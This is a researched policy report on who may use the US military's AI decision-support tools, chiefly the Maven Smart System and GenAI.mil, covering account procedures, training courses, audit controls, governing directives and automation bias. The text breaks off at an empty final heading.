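# Who may use military AI decision-support systems, how users are trained, and how their use is audited

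## What has to be governed when many units share one AI tool

A military decision-support system is software that gathers data, flags objects or proposes actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have used computers this way for decades, to plan supply runs or to plot aircraft from radar returns. Machine-learning models now do much of the flagging and proposing, and a single product can serve an entire military. The main US example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a command-and-control and targeting platform that the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by 2026. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary moved Maven fully under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial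 Intelligence Office (CDAO). He also announced that it would become a program of record, an acquisition program with formal approval and its own budget line.

An organization that gives many units the same AI tool has to decide who gets an account, what training users need before they log in, what the software records about their work, and who is accountable when a decision goes wrong. In a targeting system, a mistaken click can contribute to a death, and the people who make these four decisions mostly work in different offices.

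### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck driving along a road. A computer-vision model, software that recognizes objects in images, labels the truck a missile launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst looks at the picture, accepts the label and selects the truck as a proposed target. The software then lists the aircraft and other weapons in the area and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. These steps follow the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS described them.

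People make decisions at several points in this sequence, but the software has already shaped each one. The analyst judges the vehicles that the software has drawn a box around and may never look at the others. The person choosing an aircraft starts from a list that already has a top entry. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. An assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, credited a targeting cell of about 20 people with matching the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. A cell that small has far fewer people who could catch an error and notice that the truck is carrying pipes.

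### Whether Directive 3000.09 reaches decision support

An autonomous weapon system operates without the approval step. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, defines it as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

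By its wording, the directive does not cover a stand-alone decision-support system, because it excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system makes this less clear. Such a system may use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and set priorities among selected targets, which is close to a description of Maven. Those functions count only when they are part of a weapon system, but the directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which includes the related equipment, people and services that a weapon needs to work. A lawyer could argue that a platform through which users order strikes is related equipment. In practice the narrow reading seems to prevail. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observed that people still apply the category to the drone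 or the munition and not to the software that commands it.

The choice of reading affects the requirements for training and records. For a weapon system, the military services must certify that operators have trained in its capabilities and can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and must periodically review whether operators and commanders understand its limits. Designers must ensure that the relevant personnel can audit its technologies and data sources. The directive imposes none of these duties for a decision-support platform outside the definition, though other rules may. The directive's best-known safeguard, a review by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, would not apply to Maven on either reading, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

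The text may soon change. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

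Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for CSIS, want the update to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software directing it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Their proposal addresses a real gap but would close less of it than it first seems to, because a platform on which a person orders every strike would still fall outside the definition until someone removed the approval step. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter wording within the existing scheme, on the ground that people routinely confuse its categories. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill is broader. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law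 for military AI as well as for autonomous weapons.

The boundary between advice and action may move. Bloomberg reporters saw a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 but did not release. According to their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If both statements hold, a software update could turn a decision-support platform into one that initiates actions, with the same users and accounts.

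Until the rules change, decision support falls mainly under softer guidance: the AI ethics principles the defense secretary adopted in 2020 and a 2021 memo whose six tenets for responsible AI encourage monitoring after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, asked 10 officials how 10 military AI projects were following the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The review cannot establish how common the problem is, because it covered only 10 of more than 300 projects and some of the 10 were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, plausibly attributed the problem to the tenets being in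 a memo rather than a department instruction.

### Who controls what

Six roles matter in almost every case. Titles vary between services, and one person may hold two of them.

| Role | What they control | In the truck example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program office | The contract, the models and features in the software, and its updates | Supplies the model that draws the box |
| Authorizing official | Whether the system may run on a military network, after accepting its security risk | Lets the platform onto the classified network |
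| Data owner | Who may see a given source of data, and on what terms | Releases the drone video to the platform |
| Unit lead | Which people in the unit get accounts, and with what permissions | Lets the analyst propose targets |
| User | Which outputs to accept, reject or pass on | Accepts the label "missile launcher" |
| Approving commander | Whether the attack goes ahead | Orders the strike |

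The authorizing official assesses whether an intruder could steal or corrupt the data and whether the system has adequate protection. Permission to operate is therefore not evidence that the model can tell a launcher from a pipe truck. Data owners apply the need-to-know rule, under which people see only the information their duties require, whatever their clearance. One platform can involve many data owners. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count cited by CSIS. Unit leads and program offices also have to decide who becomes a privileged user, meaning a user who can change security settings or how the system processes data. These changes can alter what every analyst in the headquarters sees.

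Even the program office's work may be split among several offices. From 2022 until the reorganization of March 2026, CDAO paid for Maven's licenses and managed its text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, handled the computer-vision models that put boxes on analysts' screens.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort these roles by type of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output. In systemic oversight, someone watches results in aggregate and retrains or redesigns the system. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In the truck example, the analyst and the commander do real-time oversight, the program office does systemic oversight, and the authorizing official and any inspector handle compliance. The paper argues that an organization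 has to assign oversight to named people, train them and give them a place in its structure. It presents a framework, not an experiment, and its worked example is a hospital scan, but its central warning applies here too. Someone who has the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm provides only an illusion of control, so an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize an error and enough power to act on it.

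### Three control families in NIST SP 800-53

The US government already has a common vocabulary for accounts, training and records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, now in its fifth revision. It sorts them into 20 families, and the Defense Department draws on it when deciding what a system must have before it may run. Three families match the subject of this report: access control, awareness and training, and audit and accountability.

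Account Management (AC-2), from the access control family, requires an organization to name account managers, approve requests for accounts, specify each user's privileges and review all accounts at an interval it chooses. The organization must also tell the account managers when a user leaves, transfers or no longer has a need to know.

Role-Based Training (AT-3) requires the organization to give people security and privacy training that fits their role. The training must come before they get access or start their duties, and be repeated at set intervals.

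The audit family covers the audit log, a record of who did what in a system and when, kept for others to review. Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting (AU-6) requires someone to check the log at a set interval for inappropriate or unusual activity and report it to designated people.

NIST wrote these controls to protect information, so they only partly address the problem of bad decisions. A course can satisfy AT-3 by covering passwords and classified data without covering false detections. A reviewer following AU-6 looks for intruders and misuse, and would see nothing suspicious in an analyst who uses a valid account to accept forty wrong labels in a row. Organizations also choose which events to log when they set up the system, so the log may omit the model's original label or the fact that the analyst never opened the video. The White House's June 2026 memorandum went further on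 training, calling for an AI curriculum within 120 days that covers what current systems can and cannot do. But the Pentagon group that helps manage education on the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, KJZZ reported.

### Trust, error and the duty to check

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as striking the pipe truck because the screen labels it a launcher. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking a real launcher because no box appeared around it. Errors of omission are much harder to find afterwards because nobody made a visible choice.

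Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance. A person rejects automated advice that is right, or more reliable than their own judgment. An analyst who has dismissed three false boxes in a morning may dismiss a fourth that is correct. Training aims for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how accurate the system is on the task at hand. Accuracy on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading general-purpose systems that excelled at some difficult tasks and failed at simpler ones. Experiments have found both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI advice. The April US targeting doctrine cautions against depending too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian-language summary of the Bloomberg report.

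The commander's check is also a matter of law. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. The duty rests on people, but the software affects what they can practicably do. For example, a commander who can open the original video in two seconds can check the target in a way that isn't possible with only a label and a ranked list.

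### Why scale changes the problem

A team of 20 that builds a tool for its own use can manage most of this by talking. The developer sits near the analyst, hears about errors like the pipe truck, and fixes the model. This arrangement stops being enough well before a tool has 80,000 users.

Staff turnover is one cause. US service members change posts every few years and take with them what they have learned about where the model fails. Their accounts may stay open unless someone reports the move. Their replacements take over the same screen and settings, often without knowing the reasons for them.

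Units also configure the tool for themselves. According to CSIS's summary of Palantir's documentation, Maven has a feature for building, testing and releasing functions that run on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) without writing code. Two headquarters can therefore get different recommendations from the same product. The Marine Corps also holds its own Maven license, and the Navy and the Air Force run separate integration programs on top of the platform or beside it, which CSIS criticized as fragmentation. A test of one configuration, or a course written for it, may be of little use to someone who uses another.

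The hardest problem is that the people who approve accounts do not see the decisions made with the tool. A unit lead sees a request form and a training certificate, and an authorizing official sees a security file. The commander sees one recommendation at a time and usually cannot find out how similar ones turned out elsewhere. Suppose an update causes the model to label a common civilian truck as a launcher, and each of 50 headquarters meets the error twice in a month. Each could reasonably blame bad luck. Only someone who has access to all 50 headquarters' logs, knows what a wrong label looks like, and has the job of reading the logs could see the pattern across the 100 cases.

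## Maven Smart System: accounts and training across the US commands

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, based at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, did much to shape the Maven Smart System before the rest of the military got it. The corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer, compared the corps's team of about 20 people in the 2023 and 2024 exercises with the more than 2,000 in the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. In a passage that CSIS later quoted, she described that cell as widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

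The comparison is decent evidence about staffing but weak evidence about accuracy, since it sets an exercise beside a war and the passage gives no count of wrong targets for either. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a bolder claim that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made in October 2026. He said that 1,000 strikes in a single day once took 50 people two weeks to plan, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds a strike. Sankar sells the product. He was also describing planning, so other people may well spend longer on each target, but at that pace nearly all the checking falls to them.

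### Growth in users, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Pentagon hired Palantir to expand Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A combatant command is a joint headquarters that runs US operations in one region or for one function, such as transport. The contract had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By September 2026 all the combatant commands used Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard also plans to adopt it.

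The counts of Maven users come from different people and may not measure the same thing. CSIS put the number at more than 20,000 in May 2025, and it estimated 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Sankar told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with some 20,000 users in May 2025 and a doubling every six months, unless he was counting differently.

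Mazol connected the recent growth in users with the war in Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. The figures only partly support this. The number of users rose about two and a half times in the eight months before January and slightly more than doubled in the eight months after, so the rate of growth did not increase. More people joined in the second period, though. At least half of the people with access in September had been using Maven for less than nine months, which matters for training.

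In August 2026, the Marine Corps counted some 5,500 Marines who had used Maven in the previous month, according to Terrill, a contributor to Military Times. This is a better measure than the figures above, which don't show how many people use the system often. Monthly use is also closer to what a training office needs to know, since an unused account does little harm apart from the security risk. The Pentagon has not published a comparable figure for the whole force.

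### What an account holder can do

Part of Maven's appeal is that it saves people from collecting data by hand. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six basic capabilities. Computer-vision detection, target management, and a live map of the battlespace cover the path from a detection to a strike. A fourth capability helps staff plan and carry out operations. The fifth is a disclosure tool that tracks the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with each ally and processes sharing requests. The sixth is generative AI, meaning language models.

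Users can use the language models through several tools, including Maven Threads, where they can upload documents and ask questions about them, and Agent Studio, where they can set up an assistant with access to their organization's information and tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. An unnamed NGA official estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Terrill reported that defense officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day.

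The models write one-page reports for superiors and help identify possible targets, according to people who spoke to the BBC and were cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. A mistake in such a report is harder to catch than a wrong box around a truck. An analyst who doubts a box can look at the truck, but a commander reading one page drawn from several hundred would have to reread the originals to find what the model left out.

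Maven's uses are also spreading beyond targeting. Stanley, the head of CDAO, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was adding data on readiness, supply chains and budgets, Defense One reported. A supply planner and a targeting analyst may now hold accounts on the same platform. The permissions attached to each account separate the two users, but the armed forces have published almost nothing about how they set those permissions for Maven.

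### How a Marine gets an account

The Marine Corps has probably given the fullest public description of how people get access to Maven. It bought an enterprise license in August 2025 and issued instructions the next month in *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025). Anyone assigned or attached to a listed command, at any level and in any job, may have a Maven account if they already have one on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified up to secret. The list includes the three Marine expeditionary forces, which are the Corps' largest combat formations, as well as its schools, its warfighting laboratory and the command that runs its bases and air stations. Their subordinate units are eligible even if the list doesn't name them.

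A Marine who qualifies goes through these steps:

1. Register a digital identity certificate with GEOAxIS, a login service that NGA runs.
2. Use that identity to request an account on the Maven portal.
3. Wait for a manual review of the request.
4. After two business days without an answer, or after a refusal, contact the expeditionary force's field service representative. Marines outside the expeditionary forces contact the officers named in the message.

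With licensing by command, no one has to predict which jobs will need the tool when staff change desks during an exercise or a crisis, and units do not have to negotiate their own purchases. The disadvantage is that people could get access to targeting data without a need to know, because a SIPRNet account shows only that they are allowed to handle secret information. The manual review is the only step at which someone could ask about their duties, but the message does not identify the reviewer or give the grounds for refusing a request.

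The message also has no rules for limiting an account to certain functions, reviewing accounts periodically or closing them when a Marine moves. The NIST control on account management requires all three, so the rules may be in the system's security plan, which is not public. A unit lead relying on the message alone could get Marines onto the platform but would have no guidance on when to remove them.

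The last step also sends the Marine to a field service representative whether the request was lost or deliberately refused. That title usually refers to a contractor's technical staff in the field, and these representatives help units adopt Maven. They are well placed to find a lost request, but not to judge whether a refusal was correct.

The Marine Corps' expeditionary force in California filed an urgent request for an AI-enabled command platform, and headquarters approved the purchase in March 2025. All three expeditionary forces then took part in a field evaluation, each with a limited number of users. The evaluation was due to finish at the end of September, but weeks before then the Corps opened the platform to everyone in the listed commands who had a SIPRNet account.

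### From permission to obligation

For the first year of the license, Marines could use Maven but did not have to. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) then required units to file their situation reports through ODIN, an application inside Maven, starting July 7, 2026. Commanders therefore had to activate their own licenses and designate key personnel to do the same. The announcement contains no training requirement, but it refers to a separate order with instructions, which might contain one.

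Marines previously wrote these reports as documents and passed them from command to command. In ODIN they enter structured data, which the software combines into a dashboard for commanders, according to Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). Structured entries save time and are easy to add up, but they can also leave out uncertainty. If a platoon leader would once have written "probably two trucks, poor light" and the form has no place for "probably", the dashboard will show two trucks without that qualification.

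A further message extended access from October 1, 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the message added the Marine Forces Reserve to the earlier list and covered every network a person has permission to use, whereas the first license covered only SIPRNet. A source told Vincent that the wider access means unclassified, secret and top secret versions of Maven. Each command must also designate an implementation lead and identify the leads in the commands above and below it. Terrill said the Corps encourages the appointment, so commands may have some discretion.

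The implementation lead is a useful addition. The tasks that Vincent and Terrill reported involve licenses and coordination, and neither mentions watching for errors. But the leads are named and know their counterparts, so they could also watch for errors if the Corps assigned them that work. For example, a lead who heard two complaints about the same false label in a week could ask the other leads whether they had heard any. To make this routine, the Corps would have to give the leads time for it and access to the logs.

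### Courses, videos and visiting teams

The Marine Corps offers training but leaves most decisions about it to units. Its 2025 message pointed prospective users to short videos and briefings on SIPRNet, and to an introductory online course from NGA on imagery and mapping. A training hub inside Maven had more material, but users needed an account to open it. Units could arrange lessons with their field service representative, send people to NGA headquarters in Virginia, or ask NGA or Palantir for a mobile training team. The Corps expected heavy demand for these teams and put a central office in charge of the queue.

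The Army started later and has built something closer to a curriculum. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes a train-the-trainer week held from February 23 to 27, 2026. It prepared three groups to bring Maven into their own teaching: the Mission Command Center of Excellence, which develops training for headquarters staff; the Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers; and the data office of the command above both. The college planned to put Maven in its core course so that graduates would know the systems their next units use. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, said Maven was reaching units so fast that instructors had to get courses out as quickly as they could.

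The first builders' course followed, running from May 4 to 8. It teaches people to make their own tools inside Maven without writing much code. Stenson (2026) reported in *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* that instructors from 11 Army training centers, some as far away as Korea and Europe, learned to import, reshape and display data in the platform. They worked on problems from their own units and finished with a project. Justin Faye, a data scientist who helped design the course, said it was intended to enable every graduate to start building tools, including applications and AI agents.

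By June the Army had combined its training material into one set of courses. The Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) lists the courses. The operator course takes six hours, instead of the eight planned in March.

| Training | Length | What it teaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marine Corps videos and briefings | Short, optional | First orientation to the tools |
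| Army Senior Leader Overview Course | 2 hours | An overview for senior leaders, in a classified setting |
| Army Basic Operators Course | 6 hours | Maps and layers of data in Gaia, Maven's mapping application |
| Army Basic Builders Course | 40 hours | Bringing in, reshaping and displaying data; building applications |
| Army Advanced Builder Course (in development) | 10 days | Automating the flow of data, organizing it in new ways, building applications with AI tools |

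The Army also offers a manual with 70 tutorial videos and an AI chatbot that uses standard procedures to answer questions. These reach far more people than classroom training can. In June 2026, a team visiting Puerto Rico took about a week to train 12 soldiers of the 166th Regional Support Group, a logistics headquarters. At 12 people a visit, training the roughly 50,000 people who joined Maven between January and September would take more than 4,000 visits.

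During the Puerto Rico visit, the team also gave the 166th copies of the Maven products used by the unit that the 166th was about to replace. Col. Laura Miller, the commander, said her soldiers had lacked immediate access to Maven and needed accelerated training before they deployed. The copying put them months ahead of schedule, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence, and the group appointed an information systems officer to look after the products. The practice is sensible, but a copied dashboard would include any filter the outgoing unit had set wrongly, and it would not show which data sources that unit had learned to distrust.

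### Tests, certificates and instruction on errors

The Marine Corps messages and Army accounts of Maven training mention no test or certificate required before a person gets an account or approves a target that Maven proposed. Nor do they require instruction on the tool's typical errors before either step. The closest thing to a formal qualification is an additional skill identifier, an entry in a soldier's personnel record, which the Army plans to give graduates of the Advanced Builder Course. It would certify people who build tools in Maven, but those who accept or reject its output would still have no equivalent qualification.

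This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the leaders' overview is classified, units write their own procedures, and an instructor with six hours could easily spend one of them on false detections. Older rules also require certification for some of the people involved in a strike. Joint Staff instructions, for example, require it for those who measure target coordinates for precision weapons and those who estimate collateral damage. These people would probably catch some bad targets, but they are certified in measurement or estimation, and they could do either correctly for a truck that had been mistaken for a launcher.

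In July 2026 the Marine Corps announced a manual of "guardrails, and processes" for AI and data, and listed Maven among the platforms it covers. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* states that the aims are to speed up adoption, avoid duplicate purchases and bring projects into line with cybersecurity and portfolio rules. The stated aims do not include teaching users when to doubt a model.

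The published course descriptions mostly cover operating the software, such as drawing maps, connecting data and building dashboards. These skills help with checking, because an analyst who can find the original video is better able to test a label. But the descriptions leave out the error rates users need to judge how far to trust the model, such as how often it mistakes a pipe truck for a launcher, and whether it does so more often at dusk or from a high angle. Instructors could teach these rates only after someone had measured them for each model and region. NGA or CDAO may well have the numbers. A short card listing the five most common errors in a given theater would take little effort to produce and could fit into any of the courses above.

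Speed is the best argument for the present approach. Commanders wanted Maven during a war, and a long qualification course would have kept it from people who needed it urgently. Units without Maven also make mistakes with their older systems, and Stanley said that people watching surveillance footage get tired and distracted and miss things. This argument justifies opening accounts quickly, but it is less persuasive for the much smaller group who approve targets, since the Army could test them without delaying anyone who only needs a map.

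### The Feinberg memo of March 2026

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out the new management of Maven in a four-page memo dated March 9, 2026. DefenseScoop, which obtained a copy, reported in *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* that the memo contains almost two dozen instructions with a deadline at the end of September. CDAO was to take over system administration, oversight and support from NGA, and Reuters reported that Feinberg allowed 30 days to transfer oversight. The Army was to handle future contracts with Palantir.

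Feinberg's memo moved the role of authorizing official for Maven and its underlying cloud infrastructure from NGA to the office of the undersecretary for research and engineering. This instruction has the most bearing on access of any in the memo, because an authorizing official can make approval conditional on regular account reviews or fuller logs. The official who decides whether Maven is safe enough to run now works under the same undersecretary as CDAO, which has to deliver it. The memo missed a chance to separate the two jobs more than it created a new conflict, because NGA had also run much of the program while authorizing it. CDAO also runs Advana, a data platform whose access controls an inspector general has examined.

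Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". This was a reasonable promise after four years in which several offices shared the work, and commands should now know whom to call if Maven goes down or a model performs badly. But the accountability he described is for running a program, and it does not establish who is responsible when an analyst accepts a false label and a commander acts on it. The passages that DefenseScoop quoted also do not mention records of individual users' decisions. Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" as well, which could help with that problem if testers measured how people perform with the tool as well as how the models perform alone.

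The handover also affects the account procedure. According to the Marine Corps instructions of 2025, NGA ran identity registration, hosted the portal, provided the introductory course and offered classes at its headquarters. CDAO has had to take over these tasks, replace them or arrange for NGA to continue them. The Corps promised an updated implementation plan in October 2026, which may describe the new arrangements.

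DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the change could disrupt their work. Northern Command expected no disruption and Transportation Command had no concerns. Most of the others declined to comment or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Among outsiders, Probasco called the timeline aggressive for a program that had grown so fast, and a former senior defense official, who spoke anonymously, suspected that the rush had left many security flaws. The official was guessing from outside the program, but the Pentagon gave no information that would let anyone check the claim.

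### Whether Maven became a program of record

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that Maven met the September 2026 deadline. About two months before the deadline, a Pentagon official said only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that answer and the appointment of Army Col. Molly Solsbury to run the program. Harper's report on the September 22 conference, where Mazol gave his user numbers, repeated the deadline but did not say that the department had met it. Vincent's October 20 article did not mention the new status either.

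Feinberg allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if a task threatened to hold up delivery to users, so a delay would not have broken his instructions. The plan may also have changed. Earlier in 2026, defense leaders discussed creating a program office that would merge Maven with a system for moving data in the field and make the combination a program of record. If that happened, Maven might never formally become a program of record by itself.

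The Marine Corps had already called Maven a "Joint Program of Record" in a September 2025 message, six months before Feinberg ordered the change. The most likely explanation is that the Marine Corps confused the Maven Smart System with NGA's part of Project Maven, which supplies the computer-vision models and had become a program of record in 2023. The message described the Maven Smart System as partly NGA's work. Many official documents do not distinguish the Maven program from the software platform, although CSIS is careful to do so.

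The designation affects oversight because it gives Maven a separate budget line that Congress can question, and because Feinberg tied the testing standards and lines of accountability to it. If officials disagree about whether Maven already has the designation, they may also disagree about which testing rules apply.

### A new set of language models

During these changes, the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven. Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language tools since their introduction. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and on February 27 gave the department six months to stop using its products.

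The replacement took longer than that. A source told Reuters that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows around Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to the Reuters report *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, carried by CNA. Stanley said in mid-March that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

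Sankar said on October 11 that the department as a whole now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. Stan reported that the people who build applications pick the model. Neither Sankar nor the Pentagon has published a list of which model performs which function in Maven, so the public does not know which model produced a particular summary or recommendation. The computer-vision models are separate and did not depend on Claude.

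Sankar also said that the switch had no operational impact. That may be true in the sense that the tools kept running, but users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Each language model has its own typical mistakes, and people learn by trial and error which requests produce poor answers and which answers need a second look. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* made this point in March, when the phase-out began. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that she worried about a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages, when people would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

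This can happen even when the new model is better. Suppose the old model makes 40 errors in 1,000 summaries, 30 wrong dates and 10 wrong place names. Analysts have learned to check the dates, so they catch 30 errors and miss 10. The new model makes only 30 errors, but 5 are dates and 25 are place names. Analysts who still check only the dates catch 5 and miss 25, so two and a half times as many errors get through even though the model makes a quarter fewer.

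Nobody has published a measurement of this effect in Maven, and Kahn's wording was cautious. The effect should fade as people learn the new model, so the concern is about the weeks before they do, which fell during a war. Expert users may have the most to unlearn, because they built the most elaborate workflows and knew in the most detail where Claude went wrong. The timing was also awkward for training, because the Army developed its courses between February and June 2026, when the department had already decided to remove Claude but was still using it.

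Using several models keeps the Pentagon from depending on one company. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department would never again rely on a single model. Users, however, now have to learn the kinds of errors each model makes. A graduate of the five-day builders' course may choose a model for an application that 200 colleagues then use, and those colleagues may not know which model it is or when the builder has changed it. Maven could show the model's name and version next to each answer and store both in the audit log. Without that record, a reviewer who found a run of wrong place names in one month could not tell whether the model or the analysts had changed.

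## GenAI.mil: a general AI assistant open to the whole US department

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI assistant, on December 9, 2025, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that anyone with a common access card (the department's standard identity card) and a computer on its unclassified network can log in. By contrast, a Marine who wants to use Maven has to request an account and wait for a manual review.

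At first the platform offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. People use these language models to draft emails, summarize documents and ask questions about files they upload. They can also build agents, which are custom assistants for a repeated task. Most of this is office work that has little to do with choosing targets, but some of it can inform decisions that affect safety, such as when a sergeant asks for help with the risk assessment for a rifle range.

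### The service chatbots it replaced

In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the military's unclassified network. Leaders wanted troops to have an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into public ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. About 700,000 people across the department eventually used it. The Army developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and blocked NIPRGPT from its networks on April 17, 2025, even though the Air Force had authorized it. The Army could do this because Pentagon policy encourages authorizing officials to honor each other's approvals but does not require it, a former Air Force adviser told the magazine. Gabriel Chiulli, who made the decision for the Army, worried about conflicting guidance and missing records and doubted that the Air Force would keep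 paying for free access. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said NIPRGPT had been great for training but that he was not comfortable with its security for personal information and some contract data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025).

Three months later, the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) still described NIPRGPT as compliant with the NIST controls. The two services may have agreed on the facts and differed only on how much risk to accept. GenAI.mil removed most of the disagreement by replacing the tools. By February 2026, every branch except the Coast Guard had adopted it, although the Army also kept its older tools, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

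### Total users and daily users

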